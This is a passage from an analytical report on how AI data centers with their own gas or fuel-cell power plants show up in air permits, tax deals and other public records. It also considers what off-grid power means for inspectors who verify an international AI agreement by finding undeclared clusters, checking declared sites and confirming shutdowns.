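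Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the 250-ton threshold with a 250 MW plant that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh = 219 million g ≈ 241 short tons a year

At the same rate, a 259 MW plant would reach 250 tons. The next table applies the calculation to the reference cluster's 130 MW, using emission rates from xAI's Southaven turbines and from stack tests at Stargate Abilene. It leaves out spare generators and assumes that NOx is the pollutant that determines which permit is needed.

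| Turbines | NOx per kWh | NOx per year | Permits in a clean area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven units without SCR | 0.46 g | 577 tons | Major-source and Title V |
| Moderate controls | 0.10 g | 126 tons | Minor and Title V |
| Southaven units with SCR | 0.04 g | 50 tons | Minor |
| Rate in stack tests at Abilene | 0.02 g | 25 tons | Minor |

SCR, the catalytic treatment that makes a plant hard to detect from space, can therefore also reduce its permitting paperwork, but it doesn't usually remove the need for a permit, because states set their own, lower thresholds. Texas requires pollution controls at every new facility. Virginia requires a permit above 40 tons of NOx a year, which a plant emitting 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour would reach at about 41 MW. Some California districts require controls from 10 pounds a day, or about 2 MW at that rate. The smallest cluster that needs an air permit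 therefore depends heavily on the state.

### Why applicants stop just below a threshold

Developers build these plants to avoid waiting for the grid, but a major-source review can add years to a project. They therefore often accept a binding limit that keeps the plant's emissions just under 250 tons. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source because its equipment could exceed the threshold but its permit forbids it.

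The Southern Ute Indian Tribe (2026) publishes a permit of this kind for four gas turbines that don't serve a data center. Each turbine may emit up to 25.4 pounds of NOx an hour, so the four would emit 445 tons a year if they ran continuously at that rate. The permit allows them only 17,520 hours a year between them, half of continuous operation, which limits their emissions to about 223 tons. A separate limit caps the whole site at 230 tons.

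A limit like this barely restricts a data center if many of its generators are spares. At Stargate Frontier's ratio of generators to computing, the reference cluster would have about 240 MW of generators, nearly half of which would normally be idle or lightly loaded. But if the owner has the limit relaxed to expand, the plant must go through a full major-source review, as if it were new.

### Project Jupiter's permit applications

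Acoma originally planned to power Project Jupiter with gas turbines. In November 2025 it filed separate applications for two power plants, the East and West Microgrids. West would have had 54 turbines totaling about 1,677 MW, and East would have been larger. The New Mexico Environment Department noted in a letter that East could emit 521 tons of NOx a year but that Acoma had requested a cap of 248.90 tons, 1.1 tons below the threshold for a major-source permit. The department called that limit "not practically enforceable" and told Acoma to lower it or apply for a major-source permit. Acoma lowered the requested cap for each plant to 245 tons, and the department then accepted the applications as complete.

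Splitting the project mattered far more than those last 3.9 tons. Together, the two plants could have emitted 490 tons, almost twice the major-source threshold. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told the Albuquerque Journal that the split had the effect of avoiding regulation. In its correspondence, the department treated the microgrids as separate plants. Because of the split, anyone who found only the West application would have missed more than half of the power supply.

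The caps would have been hard to meet at full output. If West's turbines had run at 1,677 MW all year, they could have emitted no more than 0.015 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour to stay within 245 tons. That is less than the rate in Abilene's stack tests, so Acoma must have expected either to use very clean turbines or to leave many of them idle.

The public submitted 7,155 comments, and the department agreed to hold a hearing. On April 27, 2026, Acoma withdrew both applications, and the department received a new one for a fuel cell plant the same day. Oracle (2026) estimates that the fuel cells will emit about 92 percent less NOx than the turbines. Holbrook and colleagues put the fuel cell plant's NOx emissions at roughly 37 tons a year. The department still classifies the plant as a major source under Title V, so some other pollutant must exceed a threshold.

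Critics also questioned the emission estimates. According to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), Bloom tested one 65 kW fuel cell and multiplied the result by 37,800. Cox argued that this could magnify a small mistake almost 40,000 times. The error in tons would grow that much, but the percentage error would stay the same, so a test result that is 10 percent too low would make the total 10 percent too low. NOx emissions would have to be more than six times the estimate to reach 250 tons. A better reason to doubt the estimates is that one fuel cell may not represent thousands of aging ones.

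The department had planned a hearing for October 19 but moved it up to September 14 after Oracle met the governor, according to KSFR's *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (2026). It also had to overhaul its comment portal because of many fraudulent comments in favor of the project. New Energy Economy, an advocacy group, asked the state's Supreme Court to stop the hearing, arguing that the gas pipeline did not yet have its own approvals. The court paused the permit process on August 23 and on September 1 refused to let even part of it resume, according to KANW's *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (2026). On September 17 it rejected the challenge and lifted the pause without giving reasons, according to Bowling's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

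In October, Oracle announced another redesign. The plant would still have 2,462 MW of fuel cells but would use no more than 1,600 MW. Oracle said the changes would cut emissions by about 35 percent, which the cap would achieve by itself. The cap is a better guide to the size of the cluster than the installed capacity. Holbrook and colleagues expect 1,300 MW of computing equipment. The cap is 23 percent above that, a plausible allowance for cooling and other losses, while the installed capacity is 89 percent above it.

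The department's lawyers said the late changes left the application "not ready for primetime". On November 3 the department and Yucca asked to cancel a hearing due to start on December 7, without proposing a new date. Willis reports in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that Yucca also gave up its right to a decision by November 23. The waiver avoided a possible denial that could have forced Yucca to start again, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ashraf in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data center projects on her first day in office, will probably decide on the permit.

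### Exemptions, fast approvals and redactions

Few projects leave as many documents as Jupiter, and one that uses the temporary engine exemption can leave none. Thirty-one portable engines of 4.25 MW each could power the reference cluster for almost a year without an air permit, unless the state had stricter rules. Replacing the engines would not extend this period, because federal rules count a replacement that does the same job towards the same 12 months.

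Federal rules don't extend this exemption to most turbines. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a turbine must meet a federal emission standard if it burns at least 10 million Btu an hour, as almost any turbine above 1 MW does, and that EPA's January 2026 turbine rule confirmed this. Mississippi nevertheless exempted xAI's turbines, and EPA is considering looser treatment of portable units.

The January rule also limits NOx from new large turbines in continuous use to 5 parts per million, which in practice requires SCR. A turbine counts as large only if it burns more than 850 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 87 MW at 35 percent efficiency, so the limit does not apply to the 16.5 and 35 MW turbines common at AI sites.

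In Texas, a plant can use a standard permit if its equipment meets emission limits the state has already set. The 560 MW fuel cell plant with the $900 permit was authorized this way in 26 days, less than the usual comment period for a minor permit. The state can also quickly stop issuing permits. In September 2026, Governor Abbott told the environmental regulator not to approve any data centers until ERCOT finished its audit. Reviews resumed in November, and the regulator has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

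Ohio's 45-day approval process requires neither public notice nor consultation with local officials. A plant approved this way may still have an air permit file. A 73 MW fuel cell installation at Amazon's data center in Hilliard, Ohio, needed both an air permit and siting approval from the state, and the city appealed the air permit in November 2025.

Applicants can also ask regulators to keep parts of a file secret. El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* describes Jupiter's turbine applications, which the state released under its public records law with the turbine models redacted. Acoma's consultant had asked for 60 days of confidentiality. The standard comment period was 30 days, so it could have ended while parts of the applications were still redacted. Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (2025) reports that the New Mexico Environmental Law Center,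 a nonprofit law firm, complained that large portions were missing and asked for more time to comment.

The redactions lasted longer at Ridgeline, a project in Tucker County, West Virginia. In 2025 a company called Fundamental Data applied to build a gas-fired power plant there for a data center, and the public copy of its application had large parts blacked out. The state accepted the company's claim that the redacted details were trade secrets and issued the permit that August.

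The Clean Air Act doesn't let companies treat their emission figures as trade secrets, but those figures are much less informative without the equipment models. A limit of 100 tons of NOx a year could fit 104 MW of turbines emitting 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 518 MW emitting 0.02 grams. An outsider who didn't know the turbine model could be wrong about the plant's size by a factor of five.

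### Tax deals, siting approvals and company accounts

Local tax deals can reveal a site before its air permit does. Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter in September 2025, two months before Acoma filed its air permit applications. With such bonds, the local government usually takes legal title to the property and leases it back to the developer, who then pays less property tax. This is probably why El Chuqueño found the county listed as the owner of the microgrids. The bond amount is a poor guide to the project's size, since it exceeds New Mexico's yearly economic output.

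These deals can also require the developer to keep reporting. Jupiter's developers must regularly give the county data on jobs, and commissioners authorized a second breach notice after the developers did not submit a complete report by October 31, according to Chavez in *Doña Ana County Hits Project Jupiter With Second Breach Notice*. But the process isn't always open. KRWG reports that the state did not disclose the incentives it had offered one of the developers, and the New Mexico Environmental Law Center is suing the county over the meeting where it approved the bonds.

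Some states also require approval for the location of a large industrial project, which creates another public file. In Wyoming, this review takes about 18 months, but some developers avoid it by building in existing industrial parks.

Publicly traded companies must report their progress to investors. Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Returns To Fermi As Reactor Timelines Slip Further Away* (2026) reports that Fermi America, the developer of Project Matador in Texas, told investors in November 2026 that 11 of its turbines had arrived and eight more were in transit. Fermi also disclosed that none of its equipment was in service on September 30. It described its new customer for 600 MW only as an "investment-grade hyperscaler", but the Financial Times identified the customer as Amazon the next day.

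Fermi's statement that nothing was running is more reliable than its forecasts, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors about its current operations but has more leeway in its predictions. In late 2025 Fermi predicted hundreds of megawatts by early 2026, but it now expects its first power in mid-2027. Private companies don't have to publish such reports, although their listed customers and suppliers might. Nebius, for example, has disclosed a ten-year agreement for 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells at its New Jersey site.

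### From a permit to a working cluster

Cleanview identifies each site's equipment from air permits and other filings, then checks satellite images for construction. Thomas also uses past images of sites such as Stargate Abilene to estimate how long the remaining work at other sites will take. Partly because no buildings had started going up at Jupiter by April 2026, he concluded that it would probably miss its 2027 target.

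Combining sources can fill their gaps. The generators for Meta's El Paso site are rated at 450 kW each and supplied by Enchanted Rock, so Thomas infers that they are almost certainly that company's ERT500 units. An analyst who knows the model would know what to look for in an image.

An air permit doesn't show that the developer will build the plant. At Nexus Hubbard in Texas, the pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the campus has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. The developer may sign more gas contracts, or it may have applied for more than it needs in order to keep its options open. The two possibilities differ by 4,480 MW, enough to power about 3.4 million H100s, excluding cooling.

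Construction can also proceed before the permit is issued, as it has at Jupiter, because the data halls don't need the same permit as the power plant.

A permit also doesn't show who will use the electricity. Homer City, a 4.5 GW project in Pennsylvania, had no main tenant by mid-2026, and Hubbard's deal with Anthropic was only rumored. Air permits cover a plant's emissions, so an owner can generally switch from one AI company to another, or to cryptocurrency mining, without a new permit if the generators stay the same.

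Cleanview's method also works best for developers that file paperwork. It could miss a plant that never applied for a permit and that no company, journalist or neighbor had mentioned.

### Public records in the European Union and China

The European Union requires permits for power plants much smaller than the reference cluster would need. Its Industrial Emissions Directive covers plants that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more. At 35 percent efficiency, that much fuel generates 17.5 MW of electricity, enough for about 13,500 H100s. Authorities must let the public see the applications and permits, and under a 2024 revision they must publish the permits online.

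The EU's carbon market publishes each site's carbon dioxide emissions every year, a figure that is often unavailable for American off-grid plants. The market generally covers sites that can burn fuel at more than 20 MW, whether or not they have a grid connection. If the reference cluster ran all year on simple-cycle turbines, its operator would report about 587,000 tonnes. An analyst who knew the type of generator could estimate the plant's average output from that figure.

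EU law also restricts secrecy. Authorities may withhold commercial secrets, but they can't cite commercial confidentiality to refuse information on emissions. They can still refuse it to protect national defence or public security, so a government could keep the file on a military cluster secret.

China also requires power plants to hold pollution discharge permits, and a national website lists the permit holders with their addresses, pollutants and limits. Large polluters must also publish monitoring results, in some cases hourly. A coal plant that supplied only one data center would normally need a permit, so these records could partly make up for the lack of data on self-supply in China.

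The main obstacle is that the Chinese government decides what stays public. State secrets are exempt from disclosure, and Chinese data providers have cut off foreign customers from some corporate records since 2023. Public filings may therefore help foreign analysts find ordinary commercial sites, but failing to find a permit would be very weak evidence that a plant doesn't exist.

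## What on-site power does to monitoring under an AI agreement

Inspectors under an AI agreement would use electricity data for three tasks: searching for undeclared clusters, checking whether a declared site's power use matches its declared chips, and confirming that a site has shut down. On-site power hinders the search for undeclared clusters most. At a declared site, inspectors can recover most of the missing information by metering the generators, if the government lets them in.

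### Finding undeclared clusters

Utility data give investigators a list of large, steady loads, which they can compare with the declared sites. An off-grid cluster isn't on that list, and one that buys only part of its power may appear too small to attract attention.

Without a utility's customer list, investigators would have to start from other evidence, such as a short, high-capacity pipeline, an air permit, a row of cooling towers or a plume from turbines without pollution controls. None of these covers sites as completely as billing records cover a utility's customers. Some plants need no permit, and satellites can't detect the exhaust from a clean plant the size of the one powering the reference cluster.

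Chip records can limit how many hidden chips investigators would have to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, investigators would only have to find chips made before the agreement began. They use a count by Epoch AI that covers 20.2 million advanced AI chips and links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced, and treat that as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high, because a million H100s would draw 1,300 MW, ten times as much as the reference cluster, and investigators could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

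### Checking a declared site's power against its chips

The power accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose for declared sites can fail completely if the operator has a generator that the inspectors can't meter.

Suppose an operator declares the reference cluster's 100,000 H100s, which should draw 130 MW, at a site that also has a 50 MW gas plant. The table shows what inspectors would conclude from the utility meter alone, ignoring cooling and assuming every chip runs at full power.

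| Site | Actual chips | On-site power | Utility meter | Chips inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, grid power only | 100,000 | 0 | 130 MW | 100,000 |
| Honest, using its own plant | 100,000 | 50 MW | 80 MW | 62,000 |
| Violator, using its own plant for extra chips | 138,000 | 50 MW | 130 MW | 100,000 |

The violator would pass the check with 38 percent more chips than it declared, and it could use those extra chips to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in just over seven hours. The honest operator with a gas plant would appear to be missing 38,000 chips.

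A meter on every generator solves most of this problem. Adding 50 MW of local generation to the utility's 130 MW gives 180 MW, and the inspectors can ask what the extra power is for. Batteries need meters too, because they can supply power stored earlier. Good commercial meters are accurate to about 0.5 percent. At 180 MW, that is an error of 0.9 MW, enough to run about 700 H100s, so even complete metering couldn't enforce a limit of 16 chips.

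Cooling can cause a much larger error. If cooling and power losses took 10 percent of the site's electricity, the violator would use 200 MW in total. But a site with only the declared 100,000 chips could use 217 MW if cooling and losses took 40 percent, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's range. Inspectors who didn't know how efficient the cooling was might accept 200 MW as normal. They would need separate meters on the cables that supply the computers.

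The chips also rarely run at full power. If the declared chips averaged 70 percent of their rated draw, they would use 91 MW, and an inspector expecting 130 MW would miss 39 MW of other use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) proposes attaching power sensors to the chips and comparing the readings with what the declared work should need. These sensors work equally well whether the electricity comes from a utility or an on-site turbine. Precise results could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

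Undeclared chips in the same building would have no sensors. Inspectors could detect them by subtracting the sensor readings from the total power entering the computer halls. Even with sensors on the declared chips, inspectors would therefore still need to meter the generators, unless they could be sure they had found every chip.

Inspectors can use fuel accounts to check the generator meters, which an operator might tamper with. A 50 MW plant at 35 percent efficiency would burn about 11 million cubic feet of gas a day. To convert fuel use into electricity output, inspectors would need to know the type of generator, which they could confirm in one visit.

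Satellite images are less useful here. They could show the generators, but an operator can declare those as backup. They could also show the cooling equipment, which would have to handle 180 MW instead of 130 MW, a ratio of 1.38. But Epoch's estimates from cooling equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80 percent of the time, so a difference of that size could be estimation error.

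Inspecting the building would be more conclusive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks the design of nuclear facilities for hidden rooms and pipes, partly by visiting during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice. At a self-powered data center, inspectors could trace the power cables and fuel lines in the same way.

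### Confirming that a site has shut down

If a site gets all its power from the grid, a utility meter that reads zero is good evidence that the computers are off, as long as the backup generators are off too. At a site with its own power plant, the meter may read zero even when every chip is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal imaging as another possible check.

Thermal images work better for this task than for power accounting, because inspectors only have to distinguish a running plant from a cold one. If the reference cluster ran on simple-cycle turbines, shutting it down would cut the site's heat output from 371 MW to almost nothing. But an image covers only one moment, and the cluster could exceed the training limit in less than three hours. Occasional satellite images can therefore show that a site has violated a shutdown order, but they can't prove months of compliance.

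A complete shutdown is the last resort in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme. They consider it reliable even where every other check leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips from one point. A self-powered site may have several power sources to isolate. Southaven had 69 turbines in July 2026, and large batteries are common at such sites. A four-hour battery for the reference cluster would store 520 megawatt-hours, more than the 360 megawatt-hours the cluster would need to reach the training limit.

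Disconnecting the cables into the computer halls would be simpler, since power from every source has to pass through them. Wasil and colleagues describe the IAEA's tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, which inspectors examine on later visits. Inspectors could put similar seals on the switches that feed the halls and on the plant's gas valves. With cameras, they would find out sooner if someone broke a seal.

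None of this works well if the building also houses computers that have to stay on. Scher and Thiergart warn that cutting power to a whole data center could disrupt important services, so they advise against putting AI chips and other computers in the same place. Where an operator has already done so, inspectors could have the AI chips unplugged and watch them with cameras, because, as they note, chips stacked on a table are clearly not in use.

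### How far on-site power can hide a cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten describe concealment from power monitoring as "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an owner can generate electricity off-grid. This is correct for utility data, since an off-grid cluster doesn't appear in it whether the cluster draws 1 MW or 130 MW. The physical evidence, however, depends heavily on scale. The table assumes 1.3 kW per H100 and 35 percent efficiency, and excludes cooling and spare generators.

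| H100s | Power | Gas use | Heat at the site | Generators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 MMcf/d | 371 MW | 8 turbines of 16.5 MW |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.9 MMcf/d | 37 MW | 1 turbine of 16.5 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.3 MMcf/d | 3.7 MW | 3 gas generators of 0.45 MW |

The largest cluster would normally need its own pipeline and would stand out in a detailed satellite image. The smallest would use about as much fuel as an ordinary factory. A 13 MW cluster falls in between. It would still have distinctive cooling, but many industrial sites have a turbine of that size.

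Koopmanschap and Barten's broader conclusion is more cautious. They say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one of 100,000 difficult to hide. The evidence from gas-fired sites supports both judgments. There is little reason to think that inspectors would find every 13 MW plant, but the owner of a 130 MW plant would have to suppress several kinds of evidence for years. However, all the well-documented cases involve owners who weren't trying to hide their plants, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely investigated deliberate concealment.

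Scher and Thiergart's 2024 proposal for a survey of power supplies already included off-grid generation. The best evidence that such a survey can find off-grid plants comes from Southaven, whose turbines stood out in a nationwide satellite search for new NO₂ sources, but that method finds only large plants without modern pollution controls. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a survey would catch a determined government. They think a state could, with real effort, secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of generation for a training run distributed among several sites.

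Baker and colleagues' plan depends much less on the electricity supply. It has six layers of verification, each meant to be able to verify compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure the chips' power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence work

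They treat satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements, because a capable state might evade them. They also prefer to account for computing rather than electricity, because electricity has many more uses.

On-site power has little effect on these layers. A chip's security features work the same way on any supply, and a power plant brings in more people who might talk, such as its operators and fuel suppliers. But the technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems, and they describe existing chips as a challenge for their plan to verify each chip's location and owner. The personnel layers could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear. An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore have to rely more on images, fuel records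 and inspections than the plan intends, and on-site power would matter more.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, since a violator will choose the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors caught 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 60 percent of hidden clusters, a rational violator would build a hidden cluster, and better generator meters at declared sites would not change that choice. A violator could also combine a small amount of undeclared computing at a declared site with a small hidden cluster. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the overall limit.

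### Power sources with little fuel or exhaust

Most of the evidence that could replace utility data comes from burning gas, so it is less useful for detecting clusters with other power sources. Scher and Thiergart give the example of naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100. One of the largest could in principle supply the reference cluster. The output figures are only a rough guide to what a reactor could supply to a data center, because they come from Wikipedia and much of a ship reactor's power normally turns the propellers.

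A reactor needs no pipeline, emits no NOx or carbon dioxide, and can run for more than a year between refuelings. It still releases a lot of waste heat, and few countries have the specialists to build and run one. In most countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors also track the nuclear fuel. But the recognized nuclear powers don't have to open their military reactors to the IAEA, and an AI agreement would need to cover at least two of them, the United States and China.

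Hydroelectric power leaves even less evidence of this kind, because it has no fuel or exhaust and little waste heat. Nearly all the heat at the reference cluster's site would come from its chips, which would give off 130 MW. But large dams are easy to see, and most are already in public databases. A dam with a 100-meter drop would need about 150 cubic meters of water a second to generate 130 MW. A monitor who knew the river's flow could estimate the dam's total output and compare it with the power leaving on transmission lines.

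Industrial sites that already generate their own power are harder to assess because their fuel contracts, permits and hot stacks were there before any computing. Monitors could instead look for a change in what the site produces. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal. If its power supply stayed the same, diverting 130 MW to computing would cut its output by about 81,000 tonnes a year. A weak aluminum market could have the same effect, so a drop in output would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of diversion.

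With any of these power sources, the cluster would still need cooling, staff and chips. This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories.

### Combining power data with satellite images

An agreement would rely on more than one kind of evidence, so the damage from losing power data depends on what else investigators have. Suppose they could find 60 percent of undeclared clusters from power data and 80 percent from satellite images, and that the two methods are independent. These percentages are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones.

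| Evidence available | Calculation | Clusters that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Power data and images | 40% × 20% | 8% |
| Images only | 20% | 20% |
| Images only, with an on-site plant that makes clusters easier to see | 10% | 10% |

Without power data, two and a half times as many clusters escape detection. If the generators made clusters easier to see, so that images revealed 90 percent of them, investigators would recover most of the loss in detection. They would recover all of it if images revealed 92 percent.

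The increase to 90 percent is the most doubtful assumption. Off-grid sites lack some of the features that analysts usually look for, so images might even become less effective for some of these sites.

Real methods also aren't fully independent, because small clusters are harder to find with any of them. Suppose half of the clusters are large. Power data reveal 90 percent of the large clusters and 30 percent of the small ones, while images reveal all of the large clusters and 60 percent of the small ones. The averages are still 60 percent for power data and 80 percent for images, but together the two methods now miss 14 percent of all clusters instead of 8 percent, and all of the missed clusters are small. Losing power data would raise the share missed to 20 percent, so power data help less than the first calculation implied.

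Methods can also fail together because the same government controls access to them. A state that withholds utility data can withhold permits and pipeline records too. Sometimes one method depends on another, as when an analyst looks at a satellite image only because a permit gave the address. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese that cover each other's holes, which works only if the holes are in different places.

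The 8 percent figure also assumes that investigators follow up every lead from either method. If they could visit only the sites that both methods identified, they would miss 52 percent of the clusters. Inspections may well be scarce. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed only 18 on-site inspections a year.

### What a regulator, a researcher and a rival state can each see

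On-site power affects observers differently because they start with different access. The table gives the usual position of each.

| Evidence | Domestic regulator | Outside researcher | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly utility readings | Can usually obtain them | Rarely available | Needs consent or espionage |
| Generator output | Can require meters and reports | Public for some grid-connected plants | Needs consent or espionage, except for public data |
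| Fuel deliveries | Can require records | Public for some pipelines | Needs consent or espionage, except for public data |
| Satellite images | Available | Commercial images | Its own satellites and commercial images |
| Aircraft and drones | Available | Where the law allows | Needs consent |
| Site inspections | Available with legal authority | By invitation | Only under an agreement |

On-site power hinders domestic regulators the least, because they can order operators to install generator meters and hand over fuel bills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that domestic authorities usually have more precise tools than satellites. But regulators still have to know that a site exists, and current American reporting rules often leave out off-grid plants.

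A regulator's findings are useful to other countries only if those countries trust the regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could suggest it was involved.

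Outside researchers may learn more about an American site when it generates its own power. They can rarely see hourly utility readings, but an on-site gas plant may have a public air permit and turbines they can count. In a country that restricts flights and public records, they would have little beyond commercial satellite images.

Monitoring is hardest for a rival state. If a cluster is off-grid, the state's spies can't take its load data from a utility's computers, although the power plant and its fuel supplier keep their own records. The state's satellites can search for undeclared clusters without permission, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could ban governments from interfering with the satellites, as arms control treaties have done. Ground sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment, and generators would add to both. But according to Koopmanschap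 and Barten, such sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

A rival state needs the host government's cooperation to account for power use and to get lasting proof of a shutdown. An agreement could require generator meters and fuel accounts at every declared site with its own power plant, so that asking for them would not amount to an accusation. It could also make refusal a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already similarly treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a more serious breach.
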